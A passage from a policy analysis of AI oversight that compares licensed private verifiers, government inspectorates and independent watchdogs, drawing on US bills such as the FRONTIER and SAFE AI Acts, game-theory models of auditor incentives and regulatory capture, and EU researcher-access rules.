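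If an IVO learns between reports that its earlier approval no longer holds, perhaps because a model has gained an unexpected ability, it has seven days to send a supplementary report to both sides. The developer then has seven days to answer instead of 14. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check whether someone else can reproduce the IVO's findings.

If the IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. Breaking an order could cost a developer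 up to $10 million per violation per day.

The bill provides few sanctions between a bad report and an emergency order. It fines developers up to $1 million per violation per day for failures such as not hiring an IVO, refusing it access or missing a deadline for a reply, but not for having an inadequate safety programme. A developer that receives a poor report must describe what it intends to do, which can be very little. The IVO would then tell the Under Secretary in writing that this was not enough. The Under Secretary must also write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and strong rules could fill this gap. Without them, embarrassment would be the main sanction for a developer that was unsafe but not about to cause a disaster.

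### The IVO's immunity from suit

The July bill gives licensed IVOs unusual protection. If a model that an IVO assessed contributes to a catastrophe, nobody can sue the IVO for the loss. The only exception is a federal suit over death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct", a term the bill takes from the law protecting makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Plaintiffs need clear and convincing evidence, and they can't demand the IVO's documents until the IVO has had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. An IVO that followed the regulations can't be liable for willful misconduct.

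This gives a careless IVO the same protection as a careful one. It even protects a dishonest IVO against claims for lost property, because the exception covers only death and injury.

There is a practical argument for giving verifiers some protection from liability. A catastrophe could cost many times what a verification company is worth, so without a limit on liability, cautious firms might stay away and leave the work to those with little to lose. But a cap on damages would also have dealt with that problem, while keeping some of the incentive to be careful. Supporters of verification markets say that verifiers should answer for real-world outcomes. The immunity clause removes one of the usual ways of holding them accountable, leaving mainly the threat of losing their licence.

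### What the December revision changed

Trahan has since introduced a revised FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised bill still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards. In early December, Obernolte was still discussing the bill with Trahan but had not formally joined it.

The biggest reported change is that the revised bill leaves stronger state laws in force. The July version barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in several areas, including third-party auditing. Rep. Trahan's office said that clause targeted the California, New York and Illinois laws.

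King defended the July clause by arguing that companies should not have to satisfy overlapping or contradictory state rules. The clause was already narrower than an earlier draft, which would have overridden far more state law and drew a letter of opposition from more than 200 state legislators in 42 states. Duplicate audits do cost companies money, but the states are also a safeguard against capture. Under the July bill, a developer that won over the Under Secretary would have had little to fear from anyone else's audit rules. Under the December version, it would still have to deal with Illinois and any other state that decided to require more.

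### Illinois, Connecticut and California

Illinois requires much less than the FRONTIER Act would require of the largest companies. Its annual audits, which begin in 2028, check only compliance, so the law resembles the bill's middle tier, but without the bill's minimum requirements for a framework's contents.

Connecticut has chosen a pilot programme. A pilot binds few companies, but it could show whether qualified verifiers exist and what they charge before a legislature requires anyone to hire them.

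California considered a full verification scheme and did not adopt it. Senate Bill 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but developers who obtained it would have gained a defence in court if somebody later sued over harm caused by a certified model, much as in Ball's proposal.

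SB 813 protected the developer from lawsuits, whereas the July FRONTIER Act protects the verifier. Protecting the developer seems more dangerous. If a certificate saves a developer millions of dollars in lawsuits, the developer has a strong reason to seek the most lenient verifier. The FRONTIER Act gives developers less to gain from leniency, although a good report still helps them with customers and helps them avoid intervention by the Secretary of Commerce.

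Developers may need outside auditors before any of these laws takes effect. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

### What verifiers earn for being thorough

Private verifiers will do careful work only if they earn more by doing it. Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han studied this problem in *Both eyes open* (2023) using evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy whichever strategies earn the most. The players are AI companies racing each other and the private regulators that audit them. A company that skips safety work moves faster but may cause a disaster. An auditor can invest in better ways of catching unsafe companies or save the money. The government decides how to reward the auditors.

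Bova, Di Stefano and Han compared two ways of rewarding auditors. A bounty incentive pays an auditor only for catching unsafe behaviour. A vigilant incentive pays an auditor unless the government finds that it missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught.

Bounties for catching reckless companies can discourage thorough audits, even though they reward results. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a thorough audit costs $2 million more than a quick one, and the bounty is $10 million. Companies soon learn which auditors are thorough and behave recklessly only with the others. Neither kind of auditor then catches anyone or earns a bounty, but the thorough one spends $2 million more. Other auditors copy the quick one, and more companies become reckless.

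With a vigilant incentive, the thorough auditor collects its $10 million and keeps $8 million after the extra cost. The quick auditor, whose clients are reckless, collects $10 million only if the government fails to notice what it missed. If the government notices with probability *q*, the quick auditor can expect to earn

$10 million × (1 − *q*).

This is less than $8 million whenever *q* is above 20 percent. In general, a thorough audit is more profitable if *q* times the reward is greater than its extra cost.

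Bova, Di Stefano and Han warn that a government can easily choose incentives that defeat the purpose of the market, and they recommend vigilant incentives over bounties. The FRONTIER Act is closer to vigilant incentives, because an IVO earns its fee whether or not it finds a problem and can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be unsafe.

However, the simplified example also shows how much depends on *q*. The government needs skilled staff of its own to discover, fairly often, that an auditor missed something. A regulatory market was meant to reduce the need for such staff, and it may still do so, because checking a sample of audits is less work than doing them all.

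The model explicitly excludes regulatory capture, which is a large omission for anyone who wants to use private auditors as a defence against it. A captured government could reduce *q* to zero by never checking, and the quick auditor would then earn $10 million every time. An honest government can use the model to choose its incentives, but we can't learn from it whether a market of auditors would make the government more honest.

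### Are many verifiers harder to capture than one agency?

Supporters of verification markets can argue that competition protects against capture. A developer that captures one of five verifiers still faces the other four, whereas capturing a sole agency would give it control of all oversight. Rivals may also try different tests, which would make it less likely that one organisation's blind spot becomes everyone's, as happened with NIST and face recognition.

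King adds that verifiers would build reputations. Developers would avoid verifiers known for being slow, incompetent or expensive, and the Department of Commerce could revoke the licences of those that did biased or shoddy work.

The usual reply is that developers will shop for the most lenient verifier. Suppose each verifier has a one-in-ten chance of being lenient, independently of the others. With a single agency, there is a 10 percent chance that every developer gets a lenient examiner. With five verifiers, the chance that all of them are lenient is only one in 100,000, which sounds like excellent protection. But a developer that can choose needs to find only one. The chance that at least one of the five is lenient is

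1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 percent.

If each verifier independently has a 10 percent chance of being lenient, the chance that at least one of ten is lenient is 65 percent. When developers choose their own verifiers, as the July FRONTIER Act allows, adding more verifiers makes it easier to find a lenient one. If someone else assigned the verifiers, each developer's chance of getting a lenient one would stay at 10 percent, and the case for licensed private verifiers would be much stronger.

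Real verifiers become lenient in response to what their customers want, not by chance. Developers will certainly prefer a verifier that is fast, competent and cheap, but nothing on King's list of qualities gives them a reason to prefer a strict one. A thorough assessment is also likely to be slower and cost more. Some developers might still pay for strictness, because a tough verifier's report would be more convincing to customers and insurers. That works only if outsiders can tell which verifiers are tough. Since they will mostly see redacted reports about disasters that did not happen, they will have little evidence to judge by.

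The licence is then the main safeguard for standards, and a single office grants it. A developer would not have to capture five verifiers if it could persuade the Under Secretary to license a lenient one and leave it alone. Competition among verifiers does not remove the danger of agency capture, but it gives an honest agency some help, because the agency can compare verifiers' work and drop the worst without closing the whole system.

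The market may also be too small for much competition. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that at this scale government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. With so few customers, perhaps two or three verifiers could stay in business. One that lost a client after a harsh report might lose a third or half of its income, and the other verifiers would notice. A government inspector who wrote the same report would still have five developers to inspect the next year.

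## The case for government inspectors

Government inspectors, unlike private inspection companies, don't need developers to keep hiring them. Governments still leave a lot of product testing to private firms, which are often quicker and can expand more easily. The case for public inspection of frontier AI depends on showing that frontier AI belongs among the few technologies, such as aircraft, that governments inspect themselves.

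### Nine industries and who inspects them

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes to find out when governments do the auditing themselves. The researchers looked for sectors that governments class as critical infrastructure and that file many patents, which they took as a sign of fast innovation. They then picked a typical product or security system from each. Eight of the regimes are American and cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, companies' annual reports, financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, defence contractors and power grids. The ninth is the EU's system for auditing large online platforms.

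The team split each audit into developing the tests, collecting the evidence and judging it, and noted who did each part. Public bodies did more of the work under four conditions:

- The evidence is sensitive, so a leak would do damage.
- Checking the company's claims is expensive.
- The risks are uncertain, and few settled standards exist to test against.
- A failure could badly hurt people outside the company.

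Public bodies also did more where a handful of companies dominated the market, which keeps the number of audits manageable.

In civil aviation, officials are heavily involved from writing the rules to judging the results. A faulty aircraft can kill hundreds of people, and proving that an aircraft is safe takes inspections and trials in real conditions. At the other extreme, private auditors collect and judge the evidence for radio devices, and the government checks only the auditors. There are too many kinds of device for officials to test each one, and a faulty device does limited harm. The tests are also well established. Stein and colleagues counted 405 existing international standards for such devices and 21 in development.

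They scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on seven characteristics, including the four conditions above, and averaged the scores. Nuclear cybersecurity averaged 2.66, aviation 2.43 and radio devices 1.43. Advanced AI scored between 1.7 and 2.86, so it might need only slightly more public involvement than financial securities or even more than nuclear cybersecurity, depending mostly on how dangerous one thinks it is.

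Events since 2024 support the upper end of that range. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. A detailed record of how testers got the model to do this would be valuable to criminals, and most victims of an attack would never have dealt with Anthropic.

The comparison can't show that governments inspect better, because Stein and colleagues recorded who does the audits but not how well they work. A public inspectorate may exist because of a past disaster or a powerful ministry and still be worse than the private alternative.

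### Which inspections should be public?

Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies, or experts appointed by those bodies, test models for critical risks when the work needs deeper access than a customer gets. Private auditors could check a developer's management and most of its security, or run standard sets of questions through the interface that customers use. The government would accredit and supervise these private auditors.

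Secrecy is one reason for having government inspectors do some of the testing. A report on how testers got a model to plan a cyberattack could help someone else do the same. Officials can get security clearances, and some already know things about weapons that a government would hesitate to share with a private company.

One reason to have government inspectors is that they learn by inspecting. In aviation, medicine and nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies used their continuing access to companies' information to write more standardised guidelines, and over time private auditors took over some of the work. Private auditors don't always share what they learn from their access. Stein and colleagues give the example of Enron, whose financial auditors withheld information.

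Even people who prefer licensed private verifiers should want the government to do some testing first. Verifiers in a competitive market will stay honest only if officials notice fairly often when one of them has missed something. Officials who have tested frontier models themselves are much more likely to notice.

### Five developers and a few hundred inspectors

Stein and colleagues estimated the necessary staff by scaling the headcounts of other American agencies up or down. The last column shows how many people each agency would have if it oversaw an industry the size of American generative AI in 2024, about $25 billion.

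| Regime | Audit staff at public bodies | Scaled to a $25 billion industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Financial securities | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |

They concluded that a jurisdiction like the United States would need hundreds of AI inspectors. They acknowledge that their scaling is crude. The 40 nuclear staff scale up to at least 1,250 only because the nuclear sector is so small. If the AI industry grew fourfold, the estimate based on aviation would rise to between 2,400 and 3,600, even if there were still only five developers to inspect.

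Counting inspections is more informative. Stein and colleagues assume that gathering evidence about a single threat could take up to a dozen people. Suppose five developers each release four major models a year, and the government checks every model for five threats. Each inspection then takes 60 people. If it lasts six weeks, one team can do eight inspections in a 48-week working year, so the 20 models need

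20 ÷ 8 × 60 = 150 people.

Managers, lawyers and security staff might double that, but it would still be a small agency.

The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private market. Before private verifiers can inspect anyone, they have to recruit staff, find clients and, in most designs, wait for a government office to license them. A public team can start with the first developer that lets it in. Private verifiers can also compare only their own clients, while a public team would see every developer's models and could tell when one company's precautions had fallen behind the others'.

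Queues are the main practical weakness. The example allows for two and a half teams, which is enough on average, but if four developers finish models in the same month, at least one has to wait. The Institute for Security and Technology raised this problem when it reviewed a proposed federal framework that required a government evaluation before every release. Under that framework, a developer could release its model if the evaluators missed a deadline, and the evaluators could not block a release even if they finished on time. A small agency with a short deadline would then give the public very little protection.

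### What public bodies can do now

The obvious American candidate is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of NIST. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and was then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before taking its current name. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, the centre has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release.

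All of this testing is voluntary. In March 2026 the White House was still telling Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The release of Mythos alarmed the administration enough that it considered compulsory review, but the executive order that followed in June only invited companies to give the government early access.

The US centre for AI safety is in no condition to become an inspectorate soon. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes it as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. It also exists by executive order. A draft bill covered in American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* would establish it in statute and give it its own funding.

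Meanwhile, the administration has turned to private auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to hire one by December 31. This pledge is also voluntary, and it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

Britain's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. The government founded it in 2023 without giving it legal power to demand access to a model or stop a release, so a developer that disliked the institute's questions could decline the next test.

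The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers, which took effect in August 2026. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, and it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission, of which the office is part, can order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not make developers hire third-party evaluators, so oversight depends heavily on how often the office uses its own powers.

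California's transparency law, SB 53, follows an approach known as "trust but verify". Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore lets developers design their own precautions but requires them to disclose evidence about the risks, and government bodies check what the companies say. Legislators can then use that evidence when they write later laws.

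This is a sensible way to start if the checking happens, but so far SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. A July 2025 amendment would have required developers to hire third-party evaluators, but the final version only makes them disclose whether they used any. The state receives reports of serious incidents, but has no inspectors inside the companies to find the ones that go unreported. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about incidents.

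### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

Many people who want the government to set safety standards haven't asked for government inspectors. In a September 2026 letter to the leaders of the US Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits. They did not say who should carry out the audits.

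The SAFE AI Act would give much of that work to officials. Its sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. According to Hashim and colleagues, the discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the company released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

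The draft goes beyond inspection. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The draft would also include civil penalties and let states set stricter rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

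Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. But like the FRONTIER Act, the bill leaves the testing to independent verification organizations. An official would have to approve or reject a model based on their report, and may not know enough to find mistakes in it.

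An understaffed agency would also cause different problems under the two proposals. If every release needs approval, the agency would delay all developers, giving them a good reason to lobby for a bigger agency budget. If a model can be released unless an official blocks it, the agency would let dangerous models through, and developers might be content with its existing budget. The SAFE AI Act could avoid this second problem by barring a release until the evaluators had finished.

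Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly. A good agency needs time to recruit, but the voluntary testing agreements could give its first inspectors work in the meantime.

### Can a government hire good inspectors?

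A government that wants to inspect frontier models has to compete for staff with developers, who pay more. Some contributors to *Trust but Verify* changed jobs before it appeared. One went to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports under SB 53. Another went to Anthropic, and a third, Dean Ball, who had earlier proposed voluntary private certification, went to OpenAI.

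The total cost would be small, however. If each of the 150 inspectors in the earlier example cost $500,000 a year, the bill would be $75 million, less than 1 percent of the $10 billion a company must spend over three years to meet Congress's definition of a very large developer. Stein and colleagues suggest paying for public evaluators and outside auditors with a mix of taxes and industry fees. Civil service rules are a harder problem than funding. They rarely allow such salaries, so a legislature would have to make an exception.

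Private verifiers would face the same shortage of specialists, and three competing verifiers would need three teams where a public body needs one. A government can also appoint outside experts for particular tests, or keep a pool of accredited academics and engineers to call on when several models need inspecting at once. Stein and colleagues suggest that senior staff from the developer could also join the inspection team. Their knowledge would help, but they should have no say in the verdict.

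Government inspectors need to be able to run their own tests, because otherwise even technical experts will depend on the company's evidence. Technical specialists make up more than 70 percent of the Food and Drug Administration's auditing teams, yet the agency has largely deferred to manufacturers' own benchmarks for medical devices that use AI.

### One agency to capture

If a single public body does all the inspecting, a developer that captures it faces no other oversight. The body's honest mistakes also affect more inspections than they would if several inspectors shared the work. NIST, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had a serious blind spot in its face-recognition tests for years.

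Placing evaluators inside companies could make capture easier. They would see more than visiting evaluators do, but they would also get to know the engineers they were judging, and some would hope to join them. The SAFE AI Act would give developers more reason to seek influence, because a developer could gain far more from a lenient agency if that agency could also limit the growth of its models.

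Even aviation has had serious failures. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Supporters of public inspection could fairly answer that the agency had delegated too much, but a future AI agency would face the same pressure to save time by relying on the companies it inspects.

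An agency can guard against capture by moving its evaluators between companies every year or two, restricting the jobs they take after they leave, and having one group of officials collect the evidence and another judge it. State rules would remain in force under the SAFE AI Act, so a developer could not escape all oversight by winning over federal regulators. British and European evaluators may also test the same models, and if they found a danger that the American evaluators had missed, people would ask why it had been missed.

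Private verification has a similar weakness, since capturing the office that licenses verifiers could lower standards throughout the market. But a few verifiers might stay strict even then, whereas a captured inspectorate would have no separate verifiers under it. Publishing results would help outsiders tell a lenient inspectorate from a safe industry, so it is worrying that CAISSI has stopped publishing them.

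### When the government has its own interests

Governments also want things from AI developers. The Trump administration wants American companies to win a race against China, and the people pursuing that goal now have closer ties to the people who test the models. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials would move there and that the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage CAISSI. One of the two, Michael Kratsios, also attended the meeting where the six companies agreed to hire auditors.

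This arrangement gives the people who negotiate with the developers a chance to influence the test results. There may be innocent reasons for it. A White House official told The Information that there had been coordination problems, and testers may get more done if the president listens to them.

The government is also a customer. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026. The company has asked for a rehearing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority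 accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

If government inspectors had failed a Claude model during this dispute, many people would have suspected them of punishing Anthropic, even though the inspectors might have been right. If they had passed a model from a company that accepted the Pentagon's terms, people might have suspected a reward. Such a punishment or reward would not necessarily be regulatory capture, which requires industry influence, because a government can misuse an inspectorate for its own purposes without any company asking it to.

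Supporters of public inspection can reply that a statute could protect inspectors from political pressure. It could give their director a fixed term, require them to settle the tests before they know the results, and let a developer challenge a finding in court. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise due process, but a promise in an outline carries little weight. Private verifiers would also face political pressure, because a government that wanted to hurt a developer could threaten its verifier's licence.

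These protections would make public inspection much more trustworthy, but CAISI has few of them today. Until it does, someone who doesn't report to the White House needs to check the government's tests.

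## The case for watchdogs outside government and industry

Private verifiers depend on the developers that hire them, and government inspectors answer to politicians who may want something from the same developers. Charities, trade unions, universities and newspapers can be free of both ties. Supporters of outside watchdogs want to give such groups the information and legal rights to challenge developers, and regulators that fail to act.

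The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite made the classic argument for outside watchdogs in *Tripartism* (1991), which became a chapter of their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They wrote about business regulation in general and called their case purely theoretical. Under tripartism, a public-interest group would see everything the regulator sees, join its negotiations with the company, and have the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute.

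### Why cooperation invites capture

Ayres and Braithwaite start from an example by the political scientist John Scholz. A company that emits sulphur can try in good faith to pollute less or do as little as it can get away with. The regulator can overlook minor violations or enforce every rule to the letter. The table shows how much sulphur the regulator gets the company to remove each year and what the company pays.

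| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Company cooperates | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Company evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

The company saves $1 million by evading and the regulator removes 25 more tons by being strict, regardless of what the other does. In this prisoner's dilemma, they remove 75 tons for $3 million if each follows its short-term interest, when they could have removed 100 tons for $2 million.

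The two sides can escape it if they expect to keep dealing with each other. Each can play "tit for tat", which means cooperating at first and then copying the other side's last move. A company that evades the rules this year will face strict enforcement next year, so evasion stops being worthwhile.

Cooperation between regulators and companies works best when the same inspectors regularly meet the same few companies. A study of 96 Australian regulators, which Braithwaite co-wrote, found that agencies were less inclined to prosecute in those conditions. But the same conditions also help officials and companies become too close, and they make a bribe more valuable because it can buy years of leniency. Frontier AI, with roughly five developers, fits this description well. Moving inspectors between companies makes both capture and cooperation harder.

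Capture changes what the regulator wants. Suppose each side scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while a side that cheats a cooperative partner scores 5 and leaves the partner with 0. A captured regulator gives some weight, α, to the company's score, and so tries to maximise

(1 − α) × regulator's score + α × company's score.

Suppose the regulator gives weight α to the company's score and 1 − α to its own. If the company cheats and the regulator punishes it, both score 1, so the weighted total is 1. If the regulator ignores the cheating, it scores 0 and the company scores 5, so the total is 5α. Once α is above 0.2, the regulator prefers ignoring the cheating to punishing it. The company can then cheat every year, even though the regulator may still care almost four times as much about its own goals as about the company's.

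Ayres and Braithwaite think some sympathy for companies is useful because it stops a regulator from demanding expensive equipment from a company that has already found a better way to cut pollution. They call this "efficient capture", although people who use "capture" only for outcomes against the public interest wouldn't call it that. With the scores above, sympathy prevents such overreach only when α is more than 0.4, and by then the regulator has stopped punishing cheats. With other scores, the regulator can stop overreaching while it still punishes cheats, but it can't easily choose how sympathetic to become.

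### How a third player changes the game

A public-interest group with access to the regulator's information can see when a company is cheating and the regulator has done nothing. It can then criticise the regulator publicly or sue the company, so winning over the regulator is no longer enough to protect the company.

If several groups have this right, the company has to win over all of them. Say that cheating saves it $10 million and that winning over the regulator costs $3 million. Capture is then a bargain. If there are also four groups, and each costs as much to win over as the regulator, the price rises to

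(1 + 4) × $3 million = $15 million,

and the company does better by obeying the law. Some activists also have no price. Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that any company would be foolish enough to offer Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, a bribe.

An honest regulator also benefits from an outside watchdog group, because the regulator can punish a company and stay on reasonable terms with it by explaining that the group would have sued otherwise.

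Private prosecution has worked in practice. The US False Claims Act lets private citizens sue over fraud against the government, and after Congress strengthened it in the 1980s, citizens brought a surge of cases, mostly against defence contractors. But private prosecutors can only enforce what the law requires. A charity that could enforce the Illinois audit requirement, for example, could only hold developers to their own safety frameworks.

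### Who watches the watchdog?

Companies can capture watchdogs as well as regulators, and a second watchdog appointed to check the first would need checking too. Ayres and Braithwaite borrow their answer from economics. A shop without competitors may still keep its prices down if a rival could easily open next door. Similarly, a group with a seat at the negotiations has a reason to stay honest if other groups can compete for the seat and its own members can vote out its leaders. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore argue that the government should give the seat only to democratically run groups, and give it to another group if the current one loses public support.

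The group can act out of self-interest. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that car-rental firms might make good watchdogs over car quality, because they buy so many cars. By the same reasoning, hospitals and banks that rely on a chatbot could be useful watchdogs over its accuracy. But they would have less reason to worry about harm to people who never use it.

This safeguard depends on openness, which is a serious problem for frontier AI. Ayres and Braithwaite want every member of the group to have the regulator's information, so that members and rivals can tell when a leader has sold out. But no government should tell 50,000 members of a charity how a model might help someone make a biological weapon. A government could give security clearances to a few of the charity's staff, but the other members would have to trust what those staff told them.

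### Auditors without a contract

The best-known argument for outside watchdogs in AI comes from Raji and colleagues, who want more scrutiny from people with no contract with the company. They point out that such people have uncovered many of the worst failures of AI systems. Repeated outside audits revealed that Facebook still discriminated in how it showed job and housing ads after saying it would stop. Internal auditors, by contrast, tend to examine whatever worries regulators or customers. A company that sells policing software, for example, listens more to its police customers than to the people they police.

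Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit systems from other industries, including those for children's toys, company accounts and nursing homes. In every one, auditors can see information that the public cannot. They conclude that protecting company secrets is not a good enough reason to keep AI auditors out.

That conclusion is sound for auditors in general, but the comparison supports it less strongly for uninvited auditors. In all 13 systems, either the audited company or a regulator chooses the auditor. None gives confidential records to a charity or newspaper on request.

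Raji and colleagues have several proposals to help watchdogs find problems and get inside:

- A national system would collect reports of harm from the public, so that auditors know where to look. In nursing homes, complaints have predicted the results of later inspections. Poorer people may complain less, however, so the system would have to seek out their reports.
- An oversight board would vet auditors, set rules for their conduct and discipline those who break them. The model is the board that the United States created to supervise financial auditors after the collapse of Enron.
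- Accreditation would be open to public-interest groups, law firms and journalists as well as academics, who may prefer questions that lead to novel papers.
- Auditors could test a system through a controlled connection without receiving a copy of it, as NIST does with face-recognition software.
- A public register would hold at least a summary of every audit, so that a company could not bury a bad one.

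The board would be a new target for capture. If it refused to accredit a troublesome group, that group would lose its access, so rejected applicants should at least be able to appeal to a court.

### Audit washing

Critics accuse hired auditors of "audit washing", which means approving a company without properly scrutinising it. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, see this risk in any audit by a contractor, because the contractor may cater to its client's interests.

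HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, hired Cathy O'Neil's firm ORCAA for an audit. According to Raji and colleagues, the audit reviewed the documents for only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently test the company's data or models. HireVue announced the results through its own public relations channels, and anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, helped decide what questions its auditors would ask.

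Defenders of hired auditors can reply that these faults come from the contracts, and that a law can forbid such contracts. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, for example, would have required developers to publish redacted reports. Defenders can also argue that an uninvited researcher, though not bound by HireVue's conditions, would probably have seen even less of its system.

Companies can also misuse the work of watchdogs. Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy for all demographic groups, based on a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The claim did not address the main complaint against Clearview, which was about where it got its photographs of people's faces.

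The charge of audit washing is convincing when outsiders can't see what the auditor examined. A narrow audit does little harm if everyone knows it was narrow. Publishing the audit's scope would therefore remove much of the problem, though the auditor would still want to be hired again.

### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

Hartmann and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act leaves a gap by giving outside researchers and civil society no right to examine AI systems. The Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, gives researchers a right to data, but only from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The team wants similar rights under the AI Act, at least for high-risk systems, and wants them to cover charities and investigative journalists as well as academics.

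A legal right to data is much more secure than access that depends on a company's goodwill. Boutopoulou (2026) notes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that Twitter, now X, ended free data access for academics in 2023, and that Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle a year later.

Under the Digital Services Act, researchers can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as a searchable collection of posts. For internal data, they need approval from a national regulator. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, published by the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains the conditions for approval. Coimisiún na Meán handles most of the big platforms because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data safe.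 They must study a "systemic risk" in the EU, or the measures taken against one, and publish their results free of charge.

Efforts to gain access to public data have had some success. The European Commission has accepted commitments from the shopping site AliExpress, and it fined X €120 million in a case partly about researchers' access.

Access to internal data has been very slow. Researchers could apply from October 29, 2025, according to RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reported that regulators had received 49 applications by May 19 and were still assessing them. In mid-September they had still not approved any, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), an account of a talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller.

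Weller's talk described several obstacles. Regulators put applicants through rounds of questions, and a study of three platforms needs three applications. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but these are so superficial that researchers have to guess what to ask for. Some of the caution is reasonable, because the data may include the private messages or habits of millions of people. But platforms that call the data too sensitive for researchers also regularly sell data to customers.

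Frontier AI will soon provide a test. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. Search Engine Journal reports that about 159 million people in the EU use ChatGPT's search function each month. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

The Act's list of systemic risks includes threats to public security and public health, so a researcher might be able to ask how often ChatGPT has helped people with dangerous requests. The Act is much less likely to cover models that OpenAI uses only internally. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many such questions to remain open until the Commission begins supervising the service.

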